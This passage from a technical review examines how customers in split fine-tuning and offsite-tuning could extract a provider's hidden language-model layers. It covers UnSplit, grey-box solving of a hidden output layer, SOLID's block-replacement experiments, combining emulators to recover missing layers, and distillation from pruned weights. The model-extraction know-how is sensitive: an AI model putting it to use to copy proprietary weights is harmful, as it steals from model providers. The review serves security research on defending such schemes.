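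Customers can protect their text by disguising their activations, but this could make the provider's layers harder to guard. Jin and colleagues propose that the customer add a learned disturbance to the activations before sending them and use a second small network to correct the activations it gets back. A provider that accepts disguised activations can't reject activations just because no ordinary text would produce them, so a dishonest customer could probe the provider's layers with unusual vectors and claim to be protecting its privacy. Jin and colleagues do not consider this attack, since the attacker in their study is the server.

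### Copying the customer's layers instead

UnSplit, the 2021 attack by Erdoğan and colleagues, also replicates hidden layers in split learning, but the server copies the customer's layers. The server has the architecture of those layers and the activations they output, but not their weights or the input images, so it guesses both. It alternates between adjusting the image with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the image fixed, until the replica's activations match the real ones.

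UnSplit worked well when the customer had few layers. On handwritten digits, a classifier with one replicated customer layer scored 97.45%, compared with 98% for the original, but one with six replicated layers scored 63.3%. On CIFAR-10, where the original scored 71%, the score fell from 58.03% with one replicated layer to 18.54% with six.

Attacking the trunk is easier in one respect, because the customer chooses the inputs and doesn't have to guess them. But the trunk is usually far larger than the few layers a customer holds, and in the experiments in both UnSplit and Li and colleagues' paper, the copies generally got worse as the number of unknown layers grew.

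Most later research on stealing models in split learning has, like UnSplit, studied servers that steal customers' layers. *Model Rake* (2025) defends those layers against a dishonest server by having each customer run two versions of them. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) covers attacks in both directions, but its examples of attacks on the label holder's layers are gradient matching and Train, both from Li and colleagues.

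### No published theft of a language model's trunk

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts a language model's trunk from the traffic of split fine-tuning. In their 2026 survey of split fine-tuning for language models, Liu and colleagues sort the known attacks into seven classes, none of which involves a customer copying the provider's layers. Five try to learn about the customer's data: its inputs, its labels, both together, whether a given record was in the training set, or some general property. The other two corrupt the model through poisoned data or hidden triggers.

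Newer papers have not filled the gap. Jin and colleagues give the secrecy of proprietary weights as one reason to split a model, but they test only whether the server can read the customer's text. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) also treats the server as the attacker and assumes the server knows every weight in the trunk. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) examines what an untrusted cloud machine that runs up to 11 middle layers can learn about the data.

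Li and colleagues' percentages can't fill this gap either. Their attacker held six of 11 layers in the five-layer experiment, whereas the customer in Chen and colleagues' split of LLaMA2 holds only four of 32 blocks. The attacks were already failing with eight unknown layers, and the 28 transformer blocks hidden from the customer contain billions of weights. Several attacks that had worked with five layers on the server failed when the number of classes rose from ten to 100, and a language model's output has tens of thousands of possible tokens. A direct equivalent of the Train attack would start with the customer's four blocks, add 28 randomly initialized ones in the middle, and train them on the customer's text. That is close to training a large language model from scratch, and a few thousand insurance letters wouldn't be enough data.

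But a fine-tuning customer also has advantages that Li and colleagues' attacker lacked. In a three-part split, it receives the trunk's actual outputs, so it can train a replica to reproduce them directly instead of matching gradients. It also gets an output vector for every token. One pass over 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each gives it 10 million pairs of input and output vectors, a hundred times the 100,000 gradients in Li and colleagues' main experiment. The pairs are not independent, because each output also depends on the earlier tokens in its document, but the customer collects them all without doing anything suspicious.

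Many language models are free to download, so the attacker could also start the replica from the middle blocks of one with a similar architecture, instead of from random weights. If the secret model is a modified version of a public one, that first guess could be very close. Li and colleagues always started the replica from random weights, so they did not test how much a good first guess would help.

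Researchers could test all this on an open-weight language model by treating its middle 28 blocks as hidden, recording the messages from an ordinary fine-tuning run, and training a replica of the blocks on those messages. Since they would have the real blocks, they could measure how closely the replica matched them.

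## Which hidden layers are hardest to replace

In their experiments on image classifiers, Li and colleagues varied how many layers the server hid, but these were always the last layers. For language models, which layers are hidden makes a large difference when the customer already has most of the model. A hidden last layer can be easy to rebuild, but published attempts to train a substitute for a hidden first layer have failed almost completely.

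### Calculating a hidden output layer

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on text classifiers made of a public language model, BERT, and one private layer. BERT turns a text into a vector (768 numbers in BERT-base), and the private layer turns the vector into one score per class. Attackers download BERT and run their query texts through it, so they know which vector enters the private layer for every query. They don't need to choose these vectors, as long as enough of them are linearly independent.

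If the service returned the raw scores, the attacker could solve for the private layer as for any linear layer. Services usually return probabilities or their logarithms, which stay the same if a constant is added to every score. The attacker can cancel that constant by subtracting the first class's log-probability from the others. For example, the earlier 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3) gives scores of 3 and 2 for the input (1, 1), and 1 and −4 for (1, −1), so the attacker gets differences of −1 and −5. Solving p + q = −1 and p − q = −5 gives (−3, 2), the second row minus the first. A copy with rows (0, 0) and (−3, 2) produces the same probabilities as the original for every input.

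When the provider had left BERT unchanged, the copies agreed with the original on every test input. Reaching this agreement took about one query per number in the vector for a classifier that labeled reviews as positive or negative, and twice as many for one that labeled how two sentences are related. The queries could be ordinary texts of the kind the classifier was made for, so a provider would struggle to tell the attack from normal use.

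The attack worked less well when the provider had also fine-tuned BERT, because the attacker then knew the vectors only approximately. On the review classifier, agreement was about 10% below that of the best existing distillation attack, but the attack used 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. On the sentence-pair classifier, the calculation did poorly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They first distilled a copy of the whole classifier, then used the copy's version of BERT to recalculate the last layer from the same queries. This raised agreement by up to 4% over distillation alone.

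The same equations would apply to a language model if the customer held everything except the final matrix and saw probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 token positions, or a few pages of text, would in principle be enough to solve the equations.

### Two hidden blocks out of eighty

A whole transformer block isn't linear, so an attacker who lacks one has to train a replacement. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. In their setup, a provider installs its model on the customer's machines but keeps a few blocks inside protected hardware, where the customer can use them but can't read their weights. The customer can fine-tune all the other blocks. Their proposed scheme, SOLID, hides the first few blocks.

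The attacker knows the architecture and all the disclosed weights. It sees the complete model's outputs and also the vectors that leave the hidden part. Huang and colleagues gave it 51,000 examples, half of them practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and half from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The attacker fills the gap with randomly initialised blocks of the right shape and trains them in one of three ways:

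- FT-all trains the entire model, including the disclosed blocks, on the original's outputs.
- FT-closed uses the same outputs but changes only the replacement blocks.
- SEM leaves the disclosed blocks out of the training and teaches the replacement to reproduce the vectors that leave the hidden part.

To measure success, Huang and colleagues define a distillation ratio,

R(I) = (replica's expected score) / (original's expected score),

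where I is the set of hidden blocks and the scores come from comparing answers with the correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama2-70B scored 53.15. With its last two blocks hidden, the FT-all replica scored 27.75, so R = 27.75/53.15 = 52.2%. With the first two hidden, the replica scored 0.01, so R = 0.02%.

The next table shows the Llama2-70B scores averaged within each domain. The last row averages the distillation ratios of the individual benchmarks, in per cent.

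| Domain | Original | Last two of 80 blocks hidden | First two hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 74.2 | 71.6 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 65.0 | 44.7 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| World knowledge | 52.9 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Code | 24.9 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | 53.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| General ability | 62.2 | 56.5 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Average distillation ratio | – | 74.9 | 21.7 | 22.6 |

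An average ratio of about 22% makes the failed replicas look better than they were. PIQA, one of the reasoning tests, gives two possible answers per question, so guessing scores about 50. The replica without the first two blocks scored 50.49 and the original 80.69, so a replica that had learned nothing useful still got a ratio of 62.6%. The ratio also measures accuracy, not how closely a replica matches the original. On MMLU, the replica without the last two blocks scored slightly higher than the original, 63.61 to 63.09, after training on MMLU practice questions.

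The last column shows results for an attacker who trains all 80 blocks from random weights, which is as weak a baseline here as it was for image classifiers. Even so, an attacker with 78 of the genuine blocks did no better than this baseline.

The other two training methods did no better against hidden first blocks. FT-closed reached an average ratio of 22.6% and SEM 22.4%, whereas both reached more than 77% when only the last block was hidden. SEM's failure is the most surprising, because the attacker had both the inputs and the outputs of the hidden blocks. For a single block of Llama2-7B, roughly 49,000 token positions would give as many equations as unknown weights. The attacker had 51,000 whole texts, and SEM failed on that model too, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure. A different training method might succeed with the same inputs and outputs.

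### Moving the hidden block

Huang and colleagues also varied which blocks they hid in four smaller models. They hid one block at a time in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two neighbouring blocks at a time in Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, then ran FT-all. The table gives average scores over all the benchmarks.

| Hidden part | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | 51.4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
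| First block or pair | 15.8 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| Block 3, or blocks 3 and 4 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 33.0 | 26.4 |
| Halfway up | 19.0 | 17.5 | 42.8 | 36.3 |
| Last position tested | 44.4 | 38.8 | 51.9 | 42.3 |
| Everything | 16.2 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 15.9 |

In Llama2-7B, hiding any one of the tested blocks in roughly the first half protected the model as well as hiding all of it. The replicas then improved steadily as the hidden block moved towards the output. Huang and colleagues call the layer where this improvement begins the transition layer. They put it at the 14th layer in Llama2-7B and the 24th in Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers. In the two Phi models, only hiding the first pair of layers gave full protection. A provider would therefore have to find the transition layer separately for each model.

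OPT-350M, a much smaller model, did not follow this pattern. Its middle blocks were the hardest to replace, and every replica reached at least 81% of the original's average score. These percentages are high partly because the original was so weak. Even a replica of the completely hidden model reached 61%.

SOLID chooses the number of hidden blocks without running the attack. The provider replaces the first block with random weights, measures the model's loss without any training, and randomizes more blocks until the loss is at least 95% of a completely random model's. This gave one block for Llama2-7B and two for Llama2-70B. The method relies on the assumption that heavier damage to the model is harder to repair. The correlation between the loss before training and the replica's success was −0.98 in Llama2-7B but only about −0.33 in OPT-350M.

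### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support the idea of a transition with a theorem about simplified transformers. Each layer adds to every token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, which tends to make the vectors more alike. In the proof, the part shared by all the vectors doubles at every layer, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on how large the attention weights can be. If β were 0.6, ten layers would multiply the shared part by 1,024 and the differences by at most 110. In an infinitely deep network, the differences become negligible compared with the shared part, and the output no longer distinguishes one token from another.

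Now suppose the attacker has replaced one layer, a fraction α of the way up, with its own imperfect version. The replacement may shrink the shared part, but as long as it doesn't remove it completely, the layers above will keep doubling what is left. If enough layers follow, the output still collapses. The theorem guarantees this when

α < α* = log₂(2/(1 + β)),

which for β = 0.6 means a hidden layer in the first 32% of the network. For a layer above α*, there are models whose output doesn't collapse for some inputs, whatever weights the attacker chooses.

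Real models have a few dozen layers, not the infinitely many the theorem assumes, and each block also has a feedforward part and further attention weights that the theorem omits. The theorem also assumes the attacker's weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The chance of drawing exactly the correct weights is then zero, so a replica counts as a failure even if its weights are wrong only in the tenth decimal place, though in a finite model it would work perfectly well.

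A more serious problem is that the proof's two growth rates also apply to the original model. By the same reasoning, the original's output collapses for any input whose token vectors don't average exactly to zero. The theorem therefore can't explain why the original works and the replica doesn't.

One of the experiments also provides contrary evidence. The theorem assumes the attacker lacks only a layer's query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others. When Huang and colleagues hid only these two matrices in the first block of Llama2-7B, the replica scored 44.0 on average, or about 86% of the original's 51.4. Hiding all four attention matrices reduced the score to 29.0, and hiding the whole block reduced it to about 15. Much of the protection therefore came from the feedforward part, which the theorem omits.

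The case for hiding the first blocks therefore rests on the experiments, whose results have a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the theorem. If the last blocks are missing, the earlier blocks have already extracted most of the information the model uses from the text, and the replacement only has to turn it into an answer. If the first block is missing, all the later ones receive vectors unlike any they were trained on, so the attacker has to get the first block nearly right before the rest of the model becomes useful.

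### Whose first layers?

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a provider should keep the first blocks, but in split fine-tuning the customer usually runs them to keep its text private. If the provider ran them on its own servers, it would receive the customer's tokens directly. Huang and colleagues' scheme avoids this conflict by placing the protected hardware on the customer's premises, so the text stays there.

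The customer may have little privacy to lose, since activations protected text poorly in the GPT-2 experiments described earlier. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes an attack that reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the activations of a middle layer in a Llama-3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. A customer might still reasonably prefer a provider that would need an attack to recover the text over one that receives the text directly.

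Fine-tuning quality gives the provider little reason to prefer hiding the first blocks over the last. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama2-70B scored 62.40 with its first two blocks hidden and frozen, and 62.53 with its last two. The fully open model scored 64.06, and the untuned model 53.15. Hiding more blocks can reduce the gain from fine-tuning. Llama2-7B scored 28.96 on the same test with one block hidden but only 21.76 with five, barely above its untuned score of 20.24.

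### A large trunk and a larger budget

A provider that hides most of the model may be able to give customers the first two blocks without weakening its protection against FT-all. In the three-part split of LLaMA2-chat-7B described earlier, the customer holds blocks 1, 2, 31 and 32. Huang and colleagues did not test that split, but they found that hiding block 3 alone was enough to defeat FT-all on the same model. A customer who lacks blocks 3 to 30 has even less of the model, so the same attack should work no better.

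This argument doesn't work for Phi-2, where a replica recovered more than half of the original's average score when only blocks 3 and 4 were missing. The size of the trunk would have to protect it instead. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the customer held the first six blocks and the provider hid the other 26. The average distillation ratio was 22.3%, about the same as with everything hidden. The equivalent test on Llama2-70B, with 74 of 80 blocks hidden, gave 21.8%. In both tests the provider also added random noise to the logits, which may have lowered the ratios. The customer also lacked the last blocks, which it would have in a three-part split. But the results are consistent with the image-classifier experiments, in which copying generally became harder as the server hid more layers.

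More data alone barely improved the attack when the first block was hidden. Huang and colleagues increased the attack set for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, but the average ratio rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%, and the replica still scored zero on mathematics and code. When the last block was hidden instead, the same increase raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9%, so the extra examples helped an attacker who could already make progress.

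Half a million examples is still a small training set. At no more than 512 tokens each, they contain at most 256 million tokens, or little more than one for each weight in the hidden block. A commercial thief could collect far more. But if the problem lies in the training method, a better starting point could matter more than additional data. Huang and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, always started the replacement from random weights, so they did not test an attacker who starts with a block taken from a public model.

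## How much of the model an emulator hands over

In split fine-tuning, the customer has to infer the hidden layers from activations and gradients. In offsite-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in February 2023, the provider sends the customer a file of weights that can already contain most of those layers.

### Making an emulator

In offsite-tuning, a "layer" means a whole transformer block. The provider divides the model into the first few layers A₁, the middle layers E and the last few layers A₂. The customer trains A₁ and A₂ and returns them, and the provider plugs them back in around E, which stays frozen. Xiao and colleagues put two layers at each end of their language models because training both ends worked much better than training the same number of layers at one end.

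The provider then compresses E into an emulator E*. The simplest method is to drop some of the layers and connect the rest. The shortened model still works to some extent because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so that vector still reaches the next layer when one is removed.

A provider with enough computing power can also distil the emulator, which means training its remaining layers to minimise

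L = (1/N) Σ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖².

Here xᵢ is the output of A₁ for the i-th of N texts from the pretraining data. If E turned xᵢ into (2, 1) and E* turned it into (1, 3), that text would add 1² + 2² = 5 to the sum.

### Ten gaps in OPT-6.7B

OPT-6.7B is an openly available language model with 32 layers. Xiao and colleagues made two layers tunable at each end and kept 18 of the 28 in the middle, a layout they write as 2-18-2. Their algorithm spaces the kept layers evenly. It numbers the m middle layers from 0, and to keep k of them it calculates

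stride = (m − 1)/(k − 1), iⱼ = ⌊j × stride⌋ for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For OPT-6.7B, the stride is 27/17, or about 1.59. Its multiples are 0, 1.59, 3.18, 4.76, 6.35 and so on, so the algorithm keeps layers 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and so on, up to 27. It drops layers 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 26. Counted from the start of the full model, these are layers 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19, 21, 24, 27 and 29. No two of them are neighbours, so every gap is one layer wide, with an original layer on each side.

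Without distillation, the kept layers are exact copies, so the customer receives 22 of the 32 original layers unchanged, including the four tunable ones. At about 201 million weights per layer, the provider hands over 4.4 billion weights and withholds 2 billion. The customer therefore meets the strictest standard of recovery, exact weights, for more than two-thirds of the layers before attempting any attack. BLOOM-7.1B, the other large model in these experiments, has 30 layers. The customer received 16 of them, with gaps of one or two layers.

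The customer has the four layers before the first missing layer of OPT-6.7B, so it can also calculate that layer's exact input. Unlike a customer in a three-part split, it never sees the hidden part's output.

A second emulator of the same model could supply most of the missing layers. Suppose the provider also releases a slightly smaller version that keeps 17 middle layers. The stride becomes 27/16, which changes the selection of layers, and the smaller emulator contains seven of the ten layers missing from the larger one. A customer with both files would have 29 of the 32 original layers, missing only layers 5, 27 and 29. This calculation follows from the algorithm, but Xiao and colleagues do not discuss it. A provider could avoid the problem by building each smaller emulator only from layers in the next larger one.

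Distillation gives the customer a rough imitation of all the middle layers instead of exact copies of some. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and Xiao and colleagues cut its 44 middle layers to 16 before distilling them on a thirtieth of the Pile, a large collection of text. Afterwards only the four tunable layers were exact copies, but the 16 emulator layers had learned to imitate all 44, so they contained some information about the 28 that were missing. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to distil emulators of their largest models, OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B, so those emulators contained exact layers.

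### The gap as a test of secrecy

Xiao and colleagues judge secrecy by the gap between the plug-in performance and the score of the customer's own copy, which is the emulator with its tuned outer layers. If the customer's copy scores lower, they conclude that the scheme has protected the model.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the customer's copy of OPT-6.7B scored 45.0% and the plugged-in model scored 66.8%. The original scored 65.6% without any tuning, so this customer clearly needed the provider. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the customer's copy of GPT2-XL scored 92.7% and the plugged-in model scored 93.2%, a half-point gain that few customers would pay for.

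The gap almost disappeared when Xiao and colleagues tested two image models, CLIP and EVA, on six sets of photographs each. It was less than one point in all 12 comparisons. They suggest that these tasks were too easy for a larger model to have much advantage. If so, the gap depends on the customer's task as well as the emulator, and a provider can't know in advance how large it will be.

A larger gap also doesn't mean that the provider has disclosed less, so the gap is a poor measure of how much of the model a customer has received. Averaged over eight question-answering tests, the gap was about 17 points for OPT-6.7B and 10 for BLOOM-7.1B, even though the OPT customer received 69% of the original layers and the BLOOM customer only 53%. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that disclosing more widens the gap.

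### A customer who does more than fine-tune

The customer in this test trains the four outer layers, keeps the best result from five learning rates, and neither changes the emulator nor replaces its missing layers. Someone trying to steal the model would not choose to work this way. The test therefore measures how much performance a customer who follows the rules loses by using the emulator. It doesn't cover rebuilding the missing layers, which Xiao and colleagues leave to future research, along with the question of whether their method leaks information about the model.

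The easiest way to fill the gap left by a removed layer is to copy a neighbouring layer. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), short for clustering, removing and sharing, includes this step. The provider groups neighbouring layers that produce similar activations and keeps one from each group. The customer can then run that layer again in place of each one removed, without needing more weights from the provider.

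When Zhang and colleagues replaced a single layer with another from the same model, the loss stayed low as long as the two layers were close together. A neighbouring layer is therefore a much better starting point than random weights. Huang and colleagues used random weights in their replacement experiments, and one missing block in the first half of Llama2-7B was enough to defeat the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also used 22 original layers of OPT-6.7B, but their customer's copy did much better. It averaged 48.2% on the eight tests, compared with 35.6% for the copy in the original offsite-tuning experiment and 48.4% for the untuned full model. It scored 7 points below the plugged-in model, compared with 17 points in the original experiment. Repeating layers may explain only a small part of the improvement, because the two experiments also kept and trained different layers. On the smaller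 OPT-1.3B, repeating layers improved the customer's copy by only 0.4 points.

CRaSh is one of the few papers on offsite-tuning to discuss reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues regard repeating layers as the most effective way to rebuild the model, but note that the tuned copy still falls short of the untuned original. Their scores support this on only five of eight tests each for OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B. Repetition is also a weak attack, because each repeated layer must keep the same weights as its neighbour. The experiments did not include an attacker who gives the copies separate weights and trains them towards a full replica.

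A customer can also train more of the layers it already has. *FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several customers jointly train a "proxy" made of about half the original model's layers. They train small corrections throughout the proxy, not only at its ends, and the provider copies the results back into the full model. For LLaMA2-7B, the customers receive about 3.5 billion of the 7 billion weights.

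After training, the proxy of LLaMA2-7B averaged 86.0% on four GLUE language-understanding tests, while the plugged-in model averaged 80.4%. With Mistral-7B, the proxy was also ahead, by 85.6% to 84.5%. By the usual standard, the scheme gave no protection on these tasks. On four question-answering tests, the plugged-in models were far ahead, by 59.4% to 42.6% for LLaMA2-7B and by 66.9% to 47.1% for Mistral-7B. A customer could therefore keep the proxy and do without the provider for language-understanding tasks like these, but would still need the provider for question answering.

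Fan and colleagues base their case for secrecy on the proxy's score before training. For LLaMA2-7B, the proxy averaged 37.3% over eight tests, compared with 50.5% for the full model. They say their protection only reduces direct exposure of the model and offers no formal guarantee. The low starting score is weak evidence even of reduced exposure, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the proxy's average to 64.3%.

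### Useful gradients need a good imitation

A provider might respond by making the emulator much worse, but the customer needs it to train the first layers. Suppose the frozen middle multiplied its input by 3. An emulator that multiplied by 2 would return a gradient two-thirds as large as the correct one, and the first layers would still change in the right direction. An emulator that multiplied by −1 would change them in the wrong direction and make the full model worse.

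Even emulators that aren't designed for secrecy can differ from the original model enough to affect the adapters trained on them. *EMLoC* (2025) uses an emulator only to save memory, and still has to correct the trained LoRA adapters for this mismatch before moving them to the original model.

Xiao and colleagues faced this conflict when they chose a compression method. They tried removing the smallest weights and storing every weight with fewer bits, but the customer's copy then did nearly as well as the plugged-in model. They preferred dropping layers because it left a clear gap between the two. But it is the only one of these methods that gives the customer whole layers with every weight exact.

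Distillation also improved both the plugged-in model and the customer's copy. The effect is clearest in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token (lower is better). On Wikipedia text, the untuned GPT2-XL had a perplexity of 20.44. With an undistilled emulator, the plugged-in model reached only 19.69, so fine-tuning had achieved very little, and the customer's copy scored 30.48. With a distilled emulator, the plugged-in model reached 14.94. The customer's copy reached 17.64, which was better than the untuned original. The gap between the two fell from 10.79 to 2.70. Xiao and colleagues still describe the model's privacy as well preserved.

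### ScaleOT

In *ScaleOT*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024) try to get better gradients by choosing more carefully which layers to drop. Their method repeatedly replaces a random half of the layers with small networks called harmonizers and measures the loss. It rates a layer as more important if the loss tends to be low when that layer is present. The provider makes the most important layers tunable and permanently replaces the least important quarter with harmonizers trained to compensate for the missing layers. At the size used for large models, a harmonizer replacing a layer of 201 million weights would have about 2 million.

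With GPT2-XL, this gave an average plug-in score of 50.1% on the eight question-answering tests, slightly above the 49.9% from ordinary fine-tuning. But the customer's copy reached 48.5%, only 1.6 points below the plug-in score, compared with a gap of 2.9 points for the original method.

Yao and colleagues compress the remaining frozen layers to widen the gap between the customer's copy and the plugged-in model. They replace each attention matrix with a low-rank approximation, a product of two thinner matrices that keeps only the largest components. For GPT2-XL, the customer's copy fell to 45.0% and the plugged-in model to 49.3%, a gap of 4.3 points. The plug-in score dropped more for LLaMA-7B, from 61.2% to 58.2%.

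The provider still hands over much of the model. The customer's version of GPT2-XL had 1.27 billion parameters without rank compression and 1.05 billion with it, compared with 1.64 billion in the full model. The compression affects only the attention matrices, so the feedforward parts of the remaining layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard layer's weights, are still exact copies. The tunable layers, which in this scheme are the ones the provider has found most important, are also exact copies. However, releasing emulators of several sizes would be safer under this scheme than with evenly spaced layers, because a smaller emulator keeps only layers that are also in the larger one.

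### GradOT

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, treat the conflict as an optimisation problem. They look for changes to the frozen weights that increase the emulator's loss while leaving the gradients nearly the same. If compression changes the weights by δ, the score to minimise is

‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and λ sets the importance of secrecy. The first term estimates how much the gradient changes, and g·δ estimates how much the loss rises. For a single weight with gradient 0.5 and second derivative 0.1, a change of 0.2 would raise the loss by about 0.1 but shift the gradient by only 0.02. That is the kind of change the method favours.

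The score is only a rough guide. It measures gradients at the compressed layers because calculating the effect on the tunable layers would take too much memory. Both estimates also assume small changes, whereas the method deletes 20% of the neurons in each frozen feedforward part of a 7-billion-parameter model and reduces the rank of the attention matrices. The remaining neurons keep their original weights, and the emulator has about 70% as many parameters as the layers it replaces.

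The table compares the methods on OPT-1.3B by average score on the eight tests. The untuned model scored 42.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 49.9%.

| Emulator | Customer's copy | Plugged-in model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers dropped evenly | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 |
| Layers dropped evenly, then distilled | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT without rank compression | 47.1 | 50.3 | 3.2 |
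| ScaleOT | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |

GradOT has one of the widest gaps between the scores of the customer's copy and the plugged-in model, and its plugged-in model scores close to ordinary fine-tuning. On LLaMA-7B, the customer's copy scored 52.1% and the plugged-in model 58.2%. Making the emulator took about ten minutes, compared with 60 hours for distillation. But every customer's copy in the table scored higher on average than the untuned original.

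Yao and colleagues also claim better privacy because GradOT's emulator had the lowest score before fine-tuning, 27.3%. As with FedProxy, fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance. It raised the score to 45.0%, above those of the copies made with CRaSh or by dropping layers evenly.

Increasing λ does not reliably widen the gap. Yao and colleagues varied its value for the feedforward parts of OPT-1.3B and measured accuracy on OpenBookQA:

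| λ | Customer's copy | Plugged-in model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 1.8 |

The test has 500 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about two points, and the differences between the gaps may be due to chance. The fall in both scores is clearer. At the highest setting, the plugged-in model scored lower than the customer's copy did with no secrecy term.

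A provider can control disclosure more directly by sending fewer layers. Zhang and colleagues report that training an emulator with only six of 32 layers, four tunable and two frozen, still improved the full model when they plugged the trained layers back in. For a model the size of OPT-6.7B, the provider would keep 26 layers containing about 5.2 billion weights, instead of 2 billion. But the improvement was smaller than with more layers, and the full model came close to ordinary fine-tuning only when the customer had 50% to 60% of the layers.

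## Distilling a full copy from an emulator

Xiao and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and the tunable layers. The later emulator experiments don't settle this, because the customers in them only fine-tune their copy for a task. A customer could instead start from the emulator and train it further on far more data. Whether that would be worthwhile depends mainly on how much training the emulator's weights would save. Research on shrinking language models offers some indirect evidence on this.

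### How the attack would work

The customer knows the outer layers of the finished model exactly because it trained them, so only the middle is partly unknown. To restore the missing depth, an attacker would insert a new layer into each gap (ten for OPT-6.7B), then train the lengthened model on a large amount of text until its outputs resembled those of the provider's full model.

This is a better start than the random replacement blocks in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because an emulator already works to some extent with its gaps closed. If a new layer initially adds zero to the vector it receives, the emulator's behaviour stays the same, and training can improve the emulator from there.

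Besides the emulator, the attacker needs access to the finished model, text to use as prompts, and computing power. How useful this access is depends on what the service returns. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-box distillation, which can use the original model's weights, internal activations and logits, from closed-box distillation, which uses only its outputs. A customer with an emulator is somewhere between the two, with some of the original weights but only the full model's outputs.

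The attacker might choose not to restore the missing layers. A shorter model is cheaper to run, and further training might make the emulator good enough to sell at its existing size. Engineers do much the same when they prune a model, deleting part of it and retraining what remains.

### How much training inherited weights save

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much inherited weights help. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed 16 consecutive layers of its 32, and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. The shortened model averaged 64.4% on eight question-answering and reasoning tests. A model of the same shape that started from random weights scored 60.7% after the same 50 billion tokens and 66.2% after 250 billion.

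The run with 250 billion tokens includes 200 billion to account for those the larger model had already used. That makes it a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to train a large model first and prune it later. But a thief doesn't pay for the provider's training, so the relevant comparison is at 50 billion tokens, where the inherited layers added 3.7 points.

The head start was much smaller when Xu and colleagues kept eight or four of the 32 layers than when they kept 16, and it almost disappeared when they kept only two. If emulators behave the same way, a provider that sends only six of 32 layers, as Zhang and colleagues did in one experiment, gives a thief little help.

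The compression method also mattered. Of the eight variants that Xu and colleagues tested at this size, removing whole layers gave the smallest gain over a random start. The others gained between 4.6 and 8.8 points, with the largest gain coming from FLAP, which thins out every layer instead of removing any. GradOT also deletes neurons from every frozen layer, so its emulators might be more useful to a thief than layer-dropped emulators of the same size. Yet GradOT looks safer by the usual test, which is the gap in scores.

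Inherited weights help most at the beginning of training. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) removed half of the 32 layers of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B language model. After only 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, the shortened model had a loss of 2.155 on new text (a perplexity of about 8.6), compared with 3.953 (about 52) for a model of roughly the same size that started from random weights. An attacker with a small budget would therefore benefit from an emulator much more than one who could train on hundreds of billions of tokens.

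### What the full model's outputs add

Xu and colleagues retrained on plain text, without using the larger model. A thief could do the same with an emulator, and the provider would never see a query. But training on the full model's outputs can work much better. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two approaches on models with about 4 billion weights. Some runs in the table used a teacher, which is the larger model whose outputs the smaller one learns to reproduce. All the runs used equal computing, so those with a teacher trained on fewer tokens. HellaSwag tests common sense, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier.

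| Starting weights | Trained on | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain text | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Pruned from the 15B model | Plain text | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from the 15B model | Teacher's logits | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from an 8B model | Teacher's logits | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

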